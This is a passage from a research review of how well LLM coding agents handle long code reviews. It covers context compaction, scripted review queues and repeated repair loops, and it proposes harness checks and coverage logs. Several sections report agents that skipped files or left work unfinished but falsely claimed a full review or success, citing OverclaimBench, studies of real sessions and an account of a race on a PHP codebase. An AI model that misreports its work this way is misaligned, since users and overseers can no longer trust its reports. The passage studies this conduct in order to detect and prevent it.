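The study has other limitations. It measured changes in verdicts, not accuracy, and used only 21 pieces of code. Five outside raters often disagreed about which pieces were clearly good, clearly bad or borderline. Answers were limited to 100 tokens, so the models had little or no room to reason. The study is also a preprint by one author.

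Position within a single long file also affects accuracy, at least for older models. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to find security flaws in real files. The models were more likely to miss flaws that came later in a file. To check whether those flaws were just harder to find, the researchers moved the same faulty code to different places in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters. The models still missed it more often near the end of the larger files. When they named a wrong line in these cases, it was usually near the beginning of the file.

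Splitting the files into chunks raised recall by an average of 37%. For GPT-4o on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, recall rose from 31% to 41% with 500-character chunks. Precision fell because each additional chunk gave the model another chance to raise a false alarm. The reported gain is also somewhat inflated, because Sovrano and colleagues tried four chunk sizes and reported the one with the highest recall for each model and type of flaw. All six models are several generations old. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024), a literature review, cites findings that Llama models raised more false alarms on longer code, while DeepSeek models raised fewer.

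*Does Order Matter?* (2026) analysed 330,000 GitHub pull requests from 182 projects and found that in ordinary code review, too, files further down the list more often contained bugs that someone had to fix later. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. The result isn't specific to LLM reviewers, and because GitHub lists files by path, later files may also be different kinds of files.

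A literature search found no study that measures an LLM's accuracy by position in a queue of hundreds of functions. An evaluator would need to shuffle the queue, so that harder functions don't collect at one end, and plant many defects. Reliably detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 defects in the early part of the queue and 200 in the late part.

### What compaction keeps and loses

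A long review in one session also goes through compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. *CompactionRL* (2026) found that an agent's success after compaction depends on the quality of that summary. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems now compact routinely, and well before the context window is full, because accuracy can drop before it fills.

The timing of compaction affects what the agent loses. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that if the harness waits until the context window is nearly full, the model works for many steps with outdated or wrong text in its context. If the harness compacts at regular intervals, it may interrupt a subtask and delete information the agent still needs. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains coding agents to decide for themselves when to compact, after finishing a stage of the work. For a reviewing agent, a natural time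 is just after it records a verdict.

Compaction can lower an agent's performance even when the agent can look up the lost information again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents can query at any time. Agents succeeded less often when they were allowed less context, and the drop was much larger on longer tasks. A reviewing agent can likewise reopen any file, but it first has to detect that it is missing information.

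Longer sessions may harm coding less than other work. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), performance at later compactions fell on search tasks but improved on coding tasks, even though the amount of text to summarise grew in both. This is probably because the files a coding agent has edited preserve some of its progress, while a search agent's findings exist only in the conversation. The coding histories were short, though, averaging 5,500 tokens by the last compaction.

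A review lies between the two, because repairs remain in the files, but a function that the agent judged correct looks the same as one it never opened. The verdict survives only if the agent wrote it down. One port, discussed later with reference implementations, repeatedly lost its progress at compaction. The reasons for a verdict are even easier to lose. Suppose the agent noted that the Rust healing function is correct unless a caller passes zero, and that it hadn't yet checked two of the callers. If the summary shortens this to "healing function verified", no later step will prompt the agent to check those two callers.

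Compaction can also help by removing old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 12B kept its running total correct for longer when it saw only the most recent turns. That works for a total because the latest value is all the model needs from earlier turns. In a code review, however, a summary may drop an observation about function 40 that matters at function 700.

### One function per session and a queue on disk

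The most common remedies are to give each function a fresh context and let a script keep the list:

```
for each function on the list without a saved verdict:
    start a new session with the function, its requirements and the review rules
    save the verdict and the reason for it
```

The script can't lose count, and it can continue after a crash. The context contains no earlier verdicts, so the effects measured by Temkit and by Sinha and colleagues can't occur between functions. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item for this reason. He also suggests mixing items that deserve a "yes" with items that deserve a "no", but a reviewer can't do that without knowing which functions are wrong. The literature search found no controlled comparison of scripted queues with one long session for code review, so the evidence for scripted queues comes from the simpler tasks.

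Puzzles provide the closest test of splitting work this finely. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) had models solve Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, with the solution strategy in the prompt. Making each move in a separate call, with only the current position as input, was generally more reliable than producing the whole solution at once or in long stretches. But a wrong move was then permanent, because later calls had no record of how the position had arisen. Most moves in the checkers puzzle were easy, but the models got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers didn't help on those moves, because the model kept choosing the same wrong one. Pushkin and Abbé had the model plan eight moves ahead when its answers disagreed, which let o4-mini solve puzzles of 195 moves. With isolated moves and voting, it solved only 16% of puzzles of 168 moves.

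In a review, a wrong verdict on one function doesn't usually stop the model from checking the next, so it matters less that errors are permanent. Hard cases are still a problem, though showing the model more of the surrounding code might help.

Fresh contexts lose that surrounding code. Sovrano and colleagues point out that at least six of the ten most dangerous types of security flaw in 2024 often span several functions. In the healing example, the Rust port is wrong only if some caller passes zero, and a reviewer that sees only that function can't tell whether any caller does. The reviewer may be able to search the repository, but it has to start the search on its own. Two functions can also look correct separately but be incompatible, for instance if one returns a percentage and the other expects a fraction.

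Splitting the review into separate sessions also keeps the agent from carrying forward what it learns. An agent that discovers at function 50 that the codebase stores speeds as doubled integers can use that knowledge for the rest of a single-session review, but with separate sessions it has to rediscover it each time. A shared notes file restores this knowledge, but a mistake in the notes then reaches every later session, and Serval's model never corrected the false counter value without outside help. If the notes give the evidence for each rule, such as the file and line, the agent can at least check the rule in a later session.

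A script that works from a list made at the start of the review also misses functions that the repairs create, and it keeps old verdicts on functions whose helpers have since changed. To update those verdicts, the script can put a function back in the queue whenever the agent edits something that function calls. Another compromise is to group a function with its callers and helpers in one session and keep the groups small. The reviewer then has the code it needs to find errors in how the functions interact, but the prompts are longer and the context includes a few earlier verdicts.

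## Functions never read and false reports of completion

A coding agent can't judge a function it never opened, so its coverage, the share of assigned functions it read, limits how many defects it can find. An incomplete review does less harm if the agent's report reveals the gap. In an honest partial report, the agent states what it left out, so someone can read the rest. A report with an undisclosed gap contains no false statement but omits that the agent skipped some files. In a false claim of full review, the agent states that it read code it never opened.

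### OverclaimBench

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents produce each kind of report. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection.

| Task | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
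|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 53,616 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 |
| Sign-off of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 |
| Sprint plan from a software team's backlog | 519 | 133,374 | 3 |

The smallest context window among the eight proprietary models was 500,000 tokens, large enough to hold the files in any of the tasks. For the four open-weight models, the researchers could not rule out that context limits affected the results. The proprietary models ran in their developers' own harnesses, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In the prompts, the researchers did not pressure the agents to lie, and they asked each agent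 to report how it had scoped its review.

To measure what the agent had read, the researchers listed the lines that occur in only one file of the collection. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool call, whether the agent opened the file or ran a search that printed the line. Output that showed only the file's name did not count.

A program identified the runs in which the agent had touched every file. For the others, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a judge. Using the agent's final message, its saved report, and lists of the touched and untouched files, the judge classified whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it undisclosed or falsely claimed a full review. Each run was judged eight times, and all eight verdicts matched on 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were between an undisclosed gap and a false claim, both of which the researchers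 count as misleading. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 152 of those runs, did not mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a full review in 409, so it misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The last column of the table gives the misleading runs as a share of each model's incomplete runs, and the other columns give shares of all its runs.

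| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap undisclosed | False claim of full review | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82.5% |
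| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |

Some agents skipped most of the task but claimed to have completed it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In the security audit, which fits in about 17,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of the 100 files, claimed to have read the full source and missed all four planted defects. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the lines claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly everything.

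Undisclosed gaps can be harder to notice because every statement in the report may be true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its text to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line, then named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its report.

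The one-line criterion favours the agents, because an agent that sees the first line of a file with 30 functions gets credit for the whole file. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. The 67.9% figure is strict in another way, though, because a run that missed one of 519 files counts as incomplete, just like a run that missed 518. An agent could also reasonably write a one-page brief after a targeted search, which would excuse leaving files unread but not claiming to have read them.

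### Missed defects and unread files

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that didn't disclose a gap in their review missed 42.0%. Agents that reported honestly that their review was partial missed the most, 76.8%, so disclosing a gap doesn't mean the rest of the review was good. But the users who received those reports knew that the work was incomplete.

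These figures pool tasks that differ in difficulty and in how often agents finished them, so part of the 1.8-fold difference may come from the tasks. In a more direct comparison, Smyth and colleagues found that agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when all the lines needed to recognise them had appeared in tool output, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

Agents therefore missed about one in six defects in code they had read. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to check. Some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in its correct form, as if the model had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking the one it had been given. A code reviewer could make the same mistake with the Rust healing function by describing `unwrap_or(0.5)` as a faithful copy of JavaScript's `|| 0.5`, and full coverage would not reveal the error.

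OverclaimBench doesn't show how often false reports of completion occur in ordinary reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined most tasks by testing them on Claude Opus. Five tasks is also a small sample, even if each model repeats them many times.

### Dividing the reading among subagents

Some harnesses let an agent start subagents, which do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested their effect in 1,200 additional runs with three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

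| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete runs, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading, among incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Requiring subagents increased coverage and the number of defects found for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 gained the most, 26 percentage points each, and Opus 5 reported 95.7% of the planted defects. But agents were even less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. They may have less reason to suspect a gap when a subagent reports that its share is finished. The runs that stay incomplete with subagents may also differ from those that do so without them.

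A user who doesn't know whether a report is accurate is still less likely to be misled when the agent uses subagents. Based on the table, misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183 of the 600 runs (46% to 31%), because delegation led to many more complete reviews. Even with subagents, the harness has to check the final report.

### Reports in everyday coding sessions

Studies of real sessions give widely different rates, mainly because they count different things. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports. That figure includes wrong counts and unproven explanations, as well as claims about unfinished work.

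They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. The largest group, with 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent had to replace text fields on a page with drop-down lists. It changed one form, ran a successful build and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text fields. Users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with such a report.

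*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a much lower figure, 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions, but it counts only severe cases of overselling, where the agent misrepresented its work blatantly or with serious consequences, such as sending untested code to production. Marking a function as checked without reading it would often not be severe enough to count.

An agent's admission of failure seems more trustworthy than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, nine final reports on creating or optimising an agent conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. A developer with limited time should therefore check reports of success first.

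### A race through a million lines

Claude Code falsely declared success several times in one task when a developer raced it on a large codebase. The race was probably in late 2025 or early 2026, since a discussion of it uses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as the relevant measure of ability. This is one anecdote about an older model, but it shows in detail how a search can miss most of what it should find.

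The codebase was a web service of over a million lines of PHP. Its server discarded the program's state after each request, and the developer wanted to switch to one that keeps some of it in memory between requests. After the switch, data from one user's request could leak into another's. He asked Claude Code to list every place where this could happen and to write tests demonstrating as many of the leaks as possible. The prompt gave the example of a singleton (an object the program creates once and shares) that kept data after a request.

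The developer finished the same task himself in about four hours, despite interruptions to help the agent. The agent had not finished after about seven hours and 100 million tokens, although it had reported several times that the codebase was safe.

The agent began with text searches. It wrote two tests that would have failed whatever the code did, reported two critical problems and said that the program had no singletons of the kind described in the prompt. The developer replied that the search should at least have found his example. The agent then wrote one script to list the singletons and another to list the services that stored their own data. It combined the two results, got an empty file and again concluded that there were no such singletons.

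After several more rounds, in which the developer had to point out which script was failing, the agent produced a list of a few hundred places to check. The developer's own script for this step was about 40 lines long. He thought the agent's main problem was that it wrote a tool, ran it and accepted the result. He would have started from an output that a working tool had to produce.

The agent did better once it had a list and a template for the tests. It still declared the task finished too early, but with further prompting it demonstrated five of the seven leaks the developer had demonstrated, and one of four he had suspected but couldn't demonstrate. So it could do much of the difficult work, but the faulty searches had kept it from reaching the code it needed to judge.

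### Ten claimed fixes

Agents also report repairs, and a program can check some of those reports. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of code fixes on AITRAP, an online platform for AI agents, in October 2026. For each fix, they searched the named file for the protective code that the announcement described. Six announcements passed this check and four failed.

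None of the four failures is clearly a missing fix. In two, the code was in a different file from the one named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a directory that was not searched. In the fourth, the code was in the searched directories, and the authors could not reproduce their own negative verdict.

With ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 12% to 74%. The human author also operated the account that made the announcements, so the study is weak evidence about the honesty of language models.

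A second check required the file's modification time to be no earlier than the announcement, and three fixes failed it. But a fix will normally fail this check if the agent makes it before announcing it, unless someone edits the file again. A better check would compare the file before and after the claimed fix. Searching for the claimed code is still a useful quick first test because it can reveal that a fix is missing, though it can't show that a fix works.

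### Why agents leave work undone and report it as finished

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward apparent success. A grader that sees only the final report can't distinguish work an agent did from work it claimed to do, and may give a lower score to an agent that admits a gap. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI reduced these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

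The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change and still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. This doesn't refute the explanation, because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having skipped part of a feasible one. Smyth and colleagues also suggest an alternative: the training tasks may have been so short that models always did the work they reported, in which case the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it tested finished models and did not vary their training.

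Some false claims may be mistakes about what a tool returned. If an agent prints 100 files with one command and the harness cuts the output short, the agent may assume that it saw them all. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents fabricated confidently in up to 38% of runs when tools returned partial data, but tended to report failure honestly when tools refused outright. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) likewise found that agents usually report a failure honestly if the tool's output states it. Cut-off output could explain some gaps in coverage, but it is unlikely to explain why an agent would claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one.

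Agents may also stop too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-max was assigned a research project. The model wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction, and stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds without running any experiments.

But in experiments on single bug fixes, agents tend to keep working after they have solved the problem. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), researchers asked agents, as soon as one of their own tests had passed, whether they would submit their patch. The agents chose to submit in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. When they continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests 61% to 72% of the time. *Termination Lag* (2026) also describes agents that solve problems early and stop late.

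A general preference for stopping early therefore can't explain both sets of results. The difference may come from the tasks. When an agent fixes a bug, it has one patch and can always think of another test to run. When it reviews 500 files, its tool output doesn't show which ones it hasn't opened. Both sets of results suggest that agents are poor at recognising when a task is complete.

The developer in the race blamed excessive trust in self-written tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) provides indirect support. Researchers altered the results that 14 models received from web search, a subagent and a code execution tool. On average, models adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning or stated the right answer. Prompting the models to verify results reduced overreliance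 on all three tools. The tools otherwise worked, so the experiment doesn't show whether models trust their own scripts more or less.

### Completion decided by a script

In the basic agent loop, the model's final message ends the work. A harness can instead use a script to determine when the work is done, by comparing a record of what the agent has done with a list of functions made before the review. If any functions remain, the script sends the agent back to work, even if the agent reports that it has finished. A scripted queue does this automatically by giving the agent one function at a time.

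*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness of this kind. A program called a gate examines the agent's files and records whether the task is complete. The harness stores the agent's report but never uses it in the decision, and it keeps the gate's record outside the agent's workspace so the agent can't edit it. To test such a harness, a developer can pair an agent that always claims success with a gate that always records the task as incomplete, then check that the run ends without being marked complete.

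A gate that searches the agent's own list for functions without a verdict will approve the review if the agent deletes the list, because it will find no such functions. *Bounded Loops* calls a gate vacuous if it would approve a deleted or empty result. The script should therefore compare the verdicts with its own copy of the original list and treat a missing file as a failure.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) replays recorded sessions to compare the two ways of ending a task. Of 336 sessions, 114 finished correctly when the model's own signal ended them, and 164 did when the surrounding program decided. False claims of completion accounted for little of the difference. Only eight sessions had stopped because the model marked an unfinished task complete, while 62 had ended because the model omitted the expected signal. Even with the program in control, more than half of the sessions failed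 for other reasons.

A script can enforce only the requirements that someone gives it. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes requiring an agent to record evidence for each required claim before it finishes, and acknowledges that the guarantee depends on whether the requirements match what the user wants. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) distinguishes passing the named checks from behaving correctly in general. In a code review, a script can confirm that every function has a verdict, but an agent could write "correct" beside 1,000 functions without opening any of them.

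### Logging the lines an agent has read

A coverage log closes that gap by recording which lines reached the model. The harness already handles every tool result, so it can note the file, the version and the line numbers. Before it accepts a verdict, a script compares the log with the position of the function:

```
for each function on the original list:
    needed = the function's lines in the current version of the file
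    seen   = lines of that version that appeared in tool results
    if any line in needed is missing from seen:
        reject the verdict and put the function back in the queue
```

Suppose a function occupies lines 210 to 268 and the agent opened only the first 200 lines of the file. OverclaimBench's criterion would count the file as touched, but this script would reject the verdict. It would also reject a verdict based on a search that printed one line of the function. The log must record the text the model received, because a harness may shorten a long result.

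The version matters because the agent edits files during the review. After a repair, line numbers shift and the earlier reading doesn't cover the new code. A script can match unchanged functions by their text, so the agent doesn't have to reread every function in the file after one edit.

The harness can also write the coverage statement itself. If the log shows the agent read 812 of 1,000 functions, the harness can put that number at the top of the report and list the other 188. The user then doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it read. OverclaimBench's prompts already asked for such an account, which suggests that asking isn't enough.

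A log records the text the model received but not how carefully the model considered it. An agent could print every file, pass the script's check and then judge the functions by their names. The log is therefore most useful for finding functions that the agent certainly did not review.

For claims that a simple program can't check, another model can compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 2,356 claims from real sessions, using their own labels to judge its answers. When they simply asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims, the model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Their full detector, which also had instructions on the kinds of discrepancy to look for, found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. It still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so anything that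 can be checked by line number should be checked against the coverage log.

### A result that every search must return

An agent often uses a search to decide which functions to read. If the search misses a function, the agent never opens it, and the function may also be missing from the list that the script checks. To guard against this, the developer can test the search with a known positive, a case they already know belongs in the results. If the search doesn't return it, the search is faulty.

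In the race, the developer's example could have served as one. A check for it would have rejected the agent's first report and the empty file. It could also have shown which script was at fault, because the example should have appeared in the list of singletons, the list of services that stored data and the combined result. If it had appeared in both lists but not in the combined result, the fault would have been in the step that joined them. For instance, one script might have written full class names and the other short ones.

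The harness should enforce the check, since an agent that accepts its tools' output may not run it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests a related approach on online services that return plausible but wrong data without an error message. Unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of cases. With a judge model that had no further evidence, about 70% of answers were still wrong. When the judge also received the results of a consistency check, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs and 13.9% of the sound ones. The harness withholds a result from the agent if a check proves it wrong.

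One known positive tests only one pattern. An agent that knows the example can write a search that finds it and little else, so some of the known cases should stay out of the prompt. The known cases should also differ from one another, because in the PHP service, a search for singletons could return the developer's example and still miss data that leaked through a global variable or a database connection. Including a few functions that the search should not return will show whether a script just lists everything. Even a search that passes all these tests may miss other cases, and estimating how many requires a larger set of planted defects.

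## Whether repeated rounds of review and repair converge

A developer can have the agent review all the functions again to catch defects that earlier rounds missed. In each round, the agent may find and fix some of these defects, but it may also break functions that were correct. Whether the code improves depends on how often each of these happens and on how many functions are still wrong.

### A model of repair and breakage

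Suppose D of N functions are wrong. In each round, the agent repairs a wrong function with probability r and breaks a right one with probability b. The expected number of wrong functions after the round is

D(next) = D·(1 − r) + (N − D)·b

The repair rate r is the fraction of defects that the reviewer finds and correctly repairs. If it finds 75% of the defects and correctly repairs 80% of those, r is 0.6. The breakage rate b is the fraction of correct functions that the reviewer wrongly rejects and then breaks by editing. If it rejects 10% of the correct functions and a fifth of the resulting edits break something, b is 0.02.

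As an illustration, take 1,000 functions, 100 of them wrong, with these two rates. The first round repairs 60 functions and breaks 18, which leaves 58 wrong. The second leaves 42, and the next three leave 36, 34 and 33. The count settles where repairs and breakages cancel out:

floor = N·b / (r + b) = 1,000 × 0.02 / 0.62 ≈ 32

If the same review starts with only 20 wrong functions, it repairs 12 and breaks almost 20, so the count rises to about 28. Another round raises it to 30. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but it has few wrong functions to repair and many right ones to break. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) derives the same condition in terms of correct code, showing that another round does harm on average once the share of correct code exceeds r/(r + b), which is 96.8% here.

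The number of wrong functions stops falling at 32, because each round then repairs about 19 real defects and breaks about 19 other functions. The agent's log doesn't show that the number has stopped falling, so a developer who reads the list of repairs would think the code is still improving.

Because right functions far outnumber wrong ones, breaking fewer right functions helps more than finding extra defects. Halving the breakage rate b to 0.01 lowers the floor from 32 wrong functions to 16, while raising the repair rate r from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers it only to 22.

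### Defects that no round reaches

The model assumes that every wrong function has the same chance of repair, so it underestimates how many stay wrong. Suppose the agent always skips 200 of the 1,000 functions, 20 of them wrong. Among the 800 it reads, 15 contain an error it never recognises because it has learned a wrong rule about the language. Those 35 functions stay wrong however many rounds it runs. The other 785 settle at about 25 wrong, so the total ends at 60 instead of 32.

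The agent can also add errors that it can't recognise, for example by "correcting" a correct port to fit its own mistaken idea of `||`. Suppose one breakage in ten is of this kind. Starting again from 100 wrong functions, the total no longer has a floor at 32. It falls to 38 after four rounds, which is the best time to stop, and then climbs to 48 after ten.

### Measured repair and breakage rates

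*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested two models that repeatedly reviewed and repaired 800 short C++ competition programs. In each round, the model saw only the current code, without test results or any record of earlier rounds. It either rewrote the whole file or fixed only the most important bug by replacing one block of text. Hidden tests then determined whether the program was correct.

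The table gives the rates per round for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at its most deterministic setting.

| Program at the start | Form of edit | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One change at a time | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Correct | Whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Wrong | One change at a time | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Wrong | Whole file | 10.1% | 7.3% |

The repair rate exceeded the breakage rate only for whole-file edits to programs that were initially wrong. The rates also depend on the starting program, so one value each for r and b can't describe every function. Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and the researchers left larger models and multi-file projects to future work.

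Many runs ended in a cycle of making and undoing the same change. In one, the model replaced `l - k + 1` with `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Both times, its explanation supported the opposite edit. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so the result depended on when the loop stopped. Cycles were more common when the model made one change at a time. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting a whole file can keep the logic consistent, whereas a single edit may need another to compensate for it.

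The researchers also looked for a cause inside the second model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took the average difference between its internal activations on programs it confidently called buggy and on those it confidently called clean, and used this difference as a direction. When they pushed the activations away from "buggy", the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs and repaired no wrong ones. Real and imagined bugs seem to activate the same representation, which would explain why making a model more or less willing to edit raises or lowers r and b together.

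Giving a model test results raises the repair rate, but the model can still break correct code in later revisions. Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 30 faulty Python functions and made it revise each one three times, whether or not the code was already right. When the model saw a report of the failing tests, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. By the end, the model had produced a correct program and then broken it in 16.0% of the runs. When the model learned only whether the tests passed, the figures were 70.0%, 70.0% and 72.0%, so extra rounds don't always reduce the share of correct programs. An agent that was free to stop revising would avoid some of these losses.

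Outdated evidence caused much more damage. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, correct programs along with a test report. It broke 4 of 135 programs when the report covered the current code, and 34 when the report covered an earlier, faulty version. In one case, the smaller model had already fixed a cipher that shifted letters by 12 places instead of 4, but the old report led it to restore the 12 in all five runs. A long review could go wrong in the same way if the notes still list a function as faulty after the agent has repaired it.

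Training can greatly improve the balance, as it did for the ReVeal model, which had access to test results. But none of these experiments measures r and b for a strong 2026 model working through a large codebase.

### Ten Linux utilities rebuilt from their manuals

The closest test on large programs is in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Claude Code wrote new C versions of ten Linux utilities, ranging from a small `cat` to a `make` of about 14,400 lines and a `less` of about 19,600. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with an extra-high thinking budget, worked from the manuals and could not read or run the original programs, though a human operator could run them to settle an ambiguity.

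The work had five stages:

1. The agent turned the manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and added public tests where they existed.
2. It designed the program, and a second agent criticised the design until it had no further objections.
3. It implemented the checklist one item at a time and ran the tests after each change.
4. An agent in a fresh context audited the program against the manual, the checklist and the tests. It could accept the program, send it back for repair or refer an ambiguity to the operator.
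5. Another fresh agent looked for security defects. After each set of repairs, the program went through the fourth stage again.

The fourth stage is a review loop that ends when the auditor accepts the program. Small utilities needed a few rounds, and `make` needed more than 20.

The researchers report examples of both halves of the model. Audits missed some defects, which kept r below one. In `grep`, the agent had never implemented one option described in the manual. Four audits, the agent's tests and the original project's tests missed the gap, but later rounds found it. Repairs also broke working features, and some findings were false. One `grep` audit claimed that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative limit as no limit. The agent applied this "fix". The next auditor reread the manual, recognised the mistake and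 had the agent undo it.

Shafique and colleagues don't report the number of defects before and after each round, so r and b can't be estimated from their study. The study does suggest that some defects were much harder to find than others. A defect that each round finds with probability 0.6 has a 2.6% chance of surviving four rounds, so among 100 such defects one would expect two or three survivors. The missing `grep` option could be one of those. But four audits of `less` each missed the same 11 options that the program accepted and then ignored. If each audit had a 0.6 chance of finding such a defect, 11 survivors would imply about 430 similar defects at the start. More probably, the auditors all tended to miss options that the program accepts but never uses. Some of the tests had the same weakness because they checked only that the program accepted an option, and 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed.

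`make` shows how large such a blind spot can be. It had passed all the agent's tests and gone through more than 20 audits, yet it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and FFmpeg. Fixing the problems they found took about another week. These builds provided evidence from outside the manual, on which all the tests and audits were based.

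A utility may also be harder to audit than a port of individual functions, because the auditor has to notice missing features. But the auditors had a detailed manual and a checklist and could run the program, advantages that many reviewers lack.

### What the fuzz tests measured

After the audits and repairs, Shafique and colleagues compared the finished programs with the latest human-written versions by fuzz testing, which runs a program on large amounts of random input. They used both purely random data and AFL++, which keeps and modifies inputs that reach new parts of the code. A program failed if it crashed or hung.

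The researchers traced the failures to 24 distinct bugs, 19 in the human-written programs and five in the AI-written ones. None of the ten AI-written programs had more failures than its human-written counterpart, and five had fewer. The AI-written code had three hangs and two crashes, while the human-written code had four hangs and 15 crashes. The paper describes the AI-written code as more prone to hangs, which is true only as a share of its failures.

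Like other crash checks, this kind of fuzz testing detects few semantic errors because it doesn't check the output. The 11 ignored options in `less` would pass, since ignoring an option causes neither a crash nor a hang.

Some of the AI-written programs did better than the originals because they accepted less input. The original `dash`, a command shell, crashes on a certain nested construct, while the AI-written version rejects it as a syntax error. The AI-written version of `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, avoids one crash because it handles text only as single bytes, but this also makes it silently discard accented letters typed at its prompt. A tester would have to compare what the two programs do with the same input to detect a difference like this.

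The fuzz results and the audit results don't conflict, because agents can produce programs that rarely crash but still leave out documented behaviour. People had also tested the programs in the comparison and helped to correct them, so it doesn't show what the audits would have achieved alone.

### Security over repeated edits

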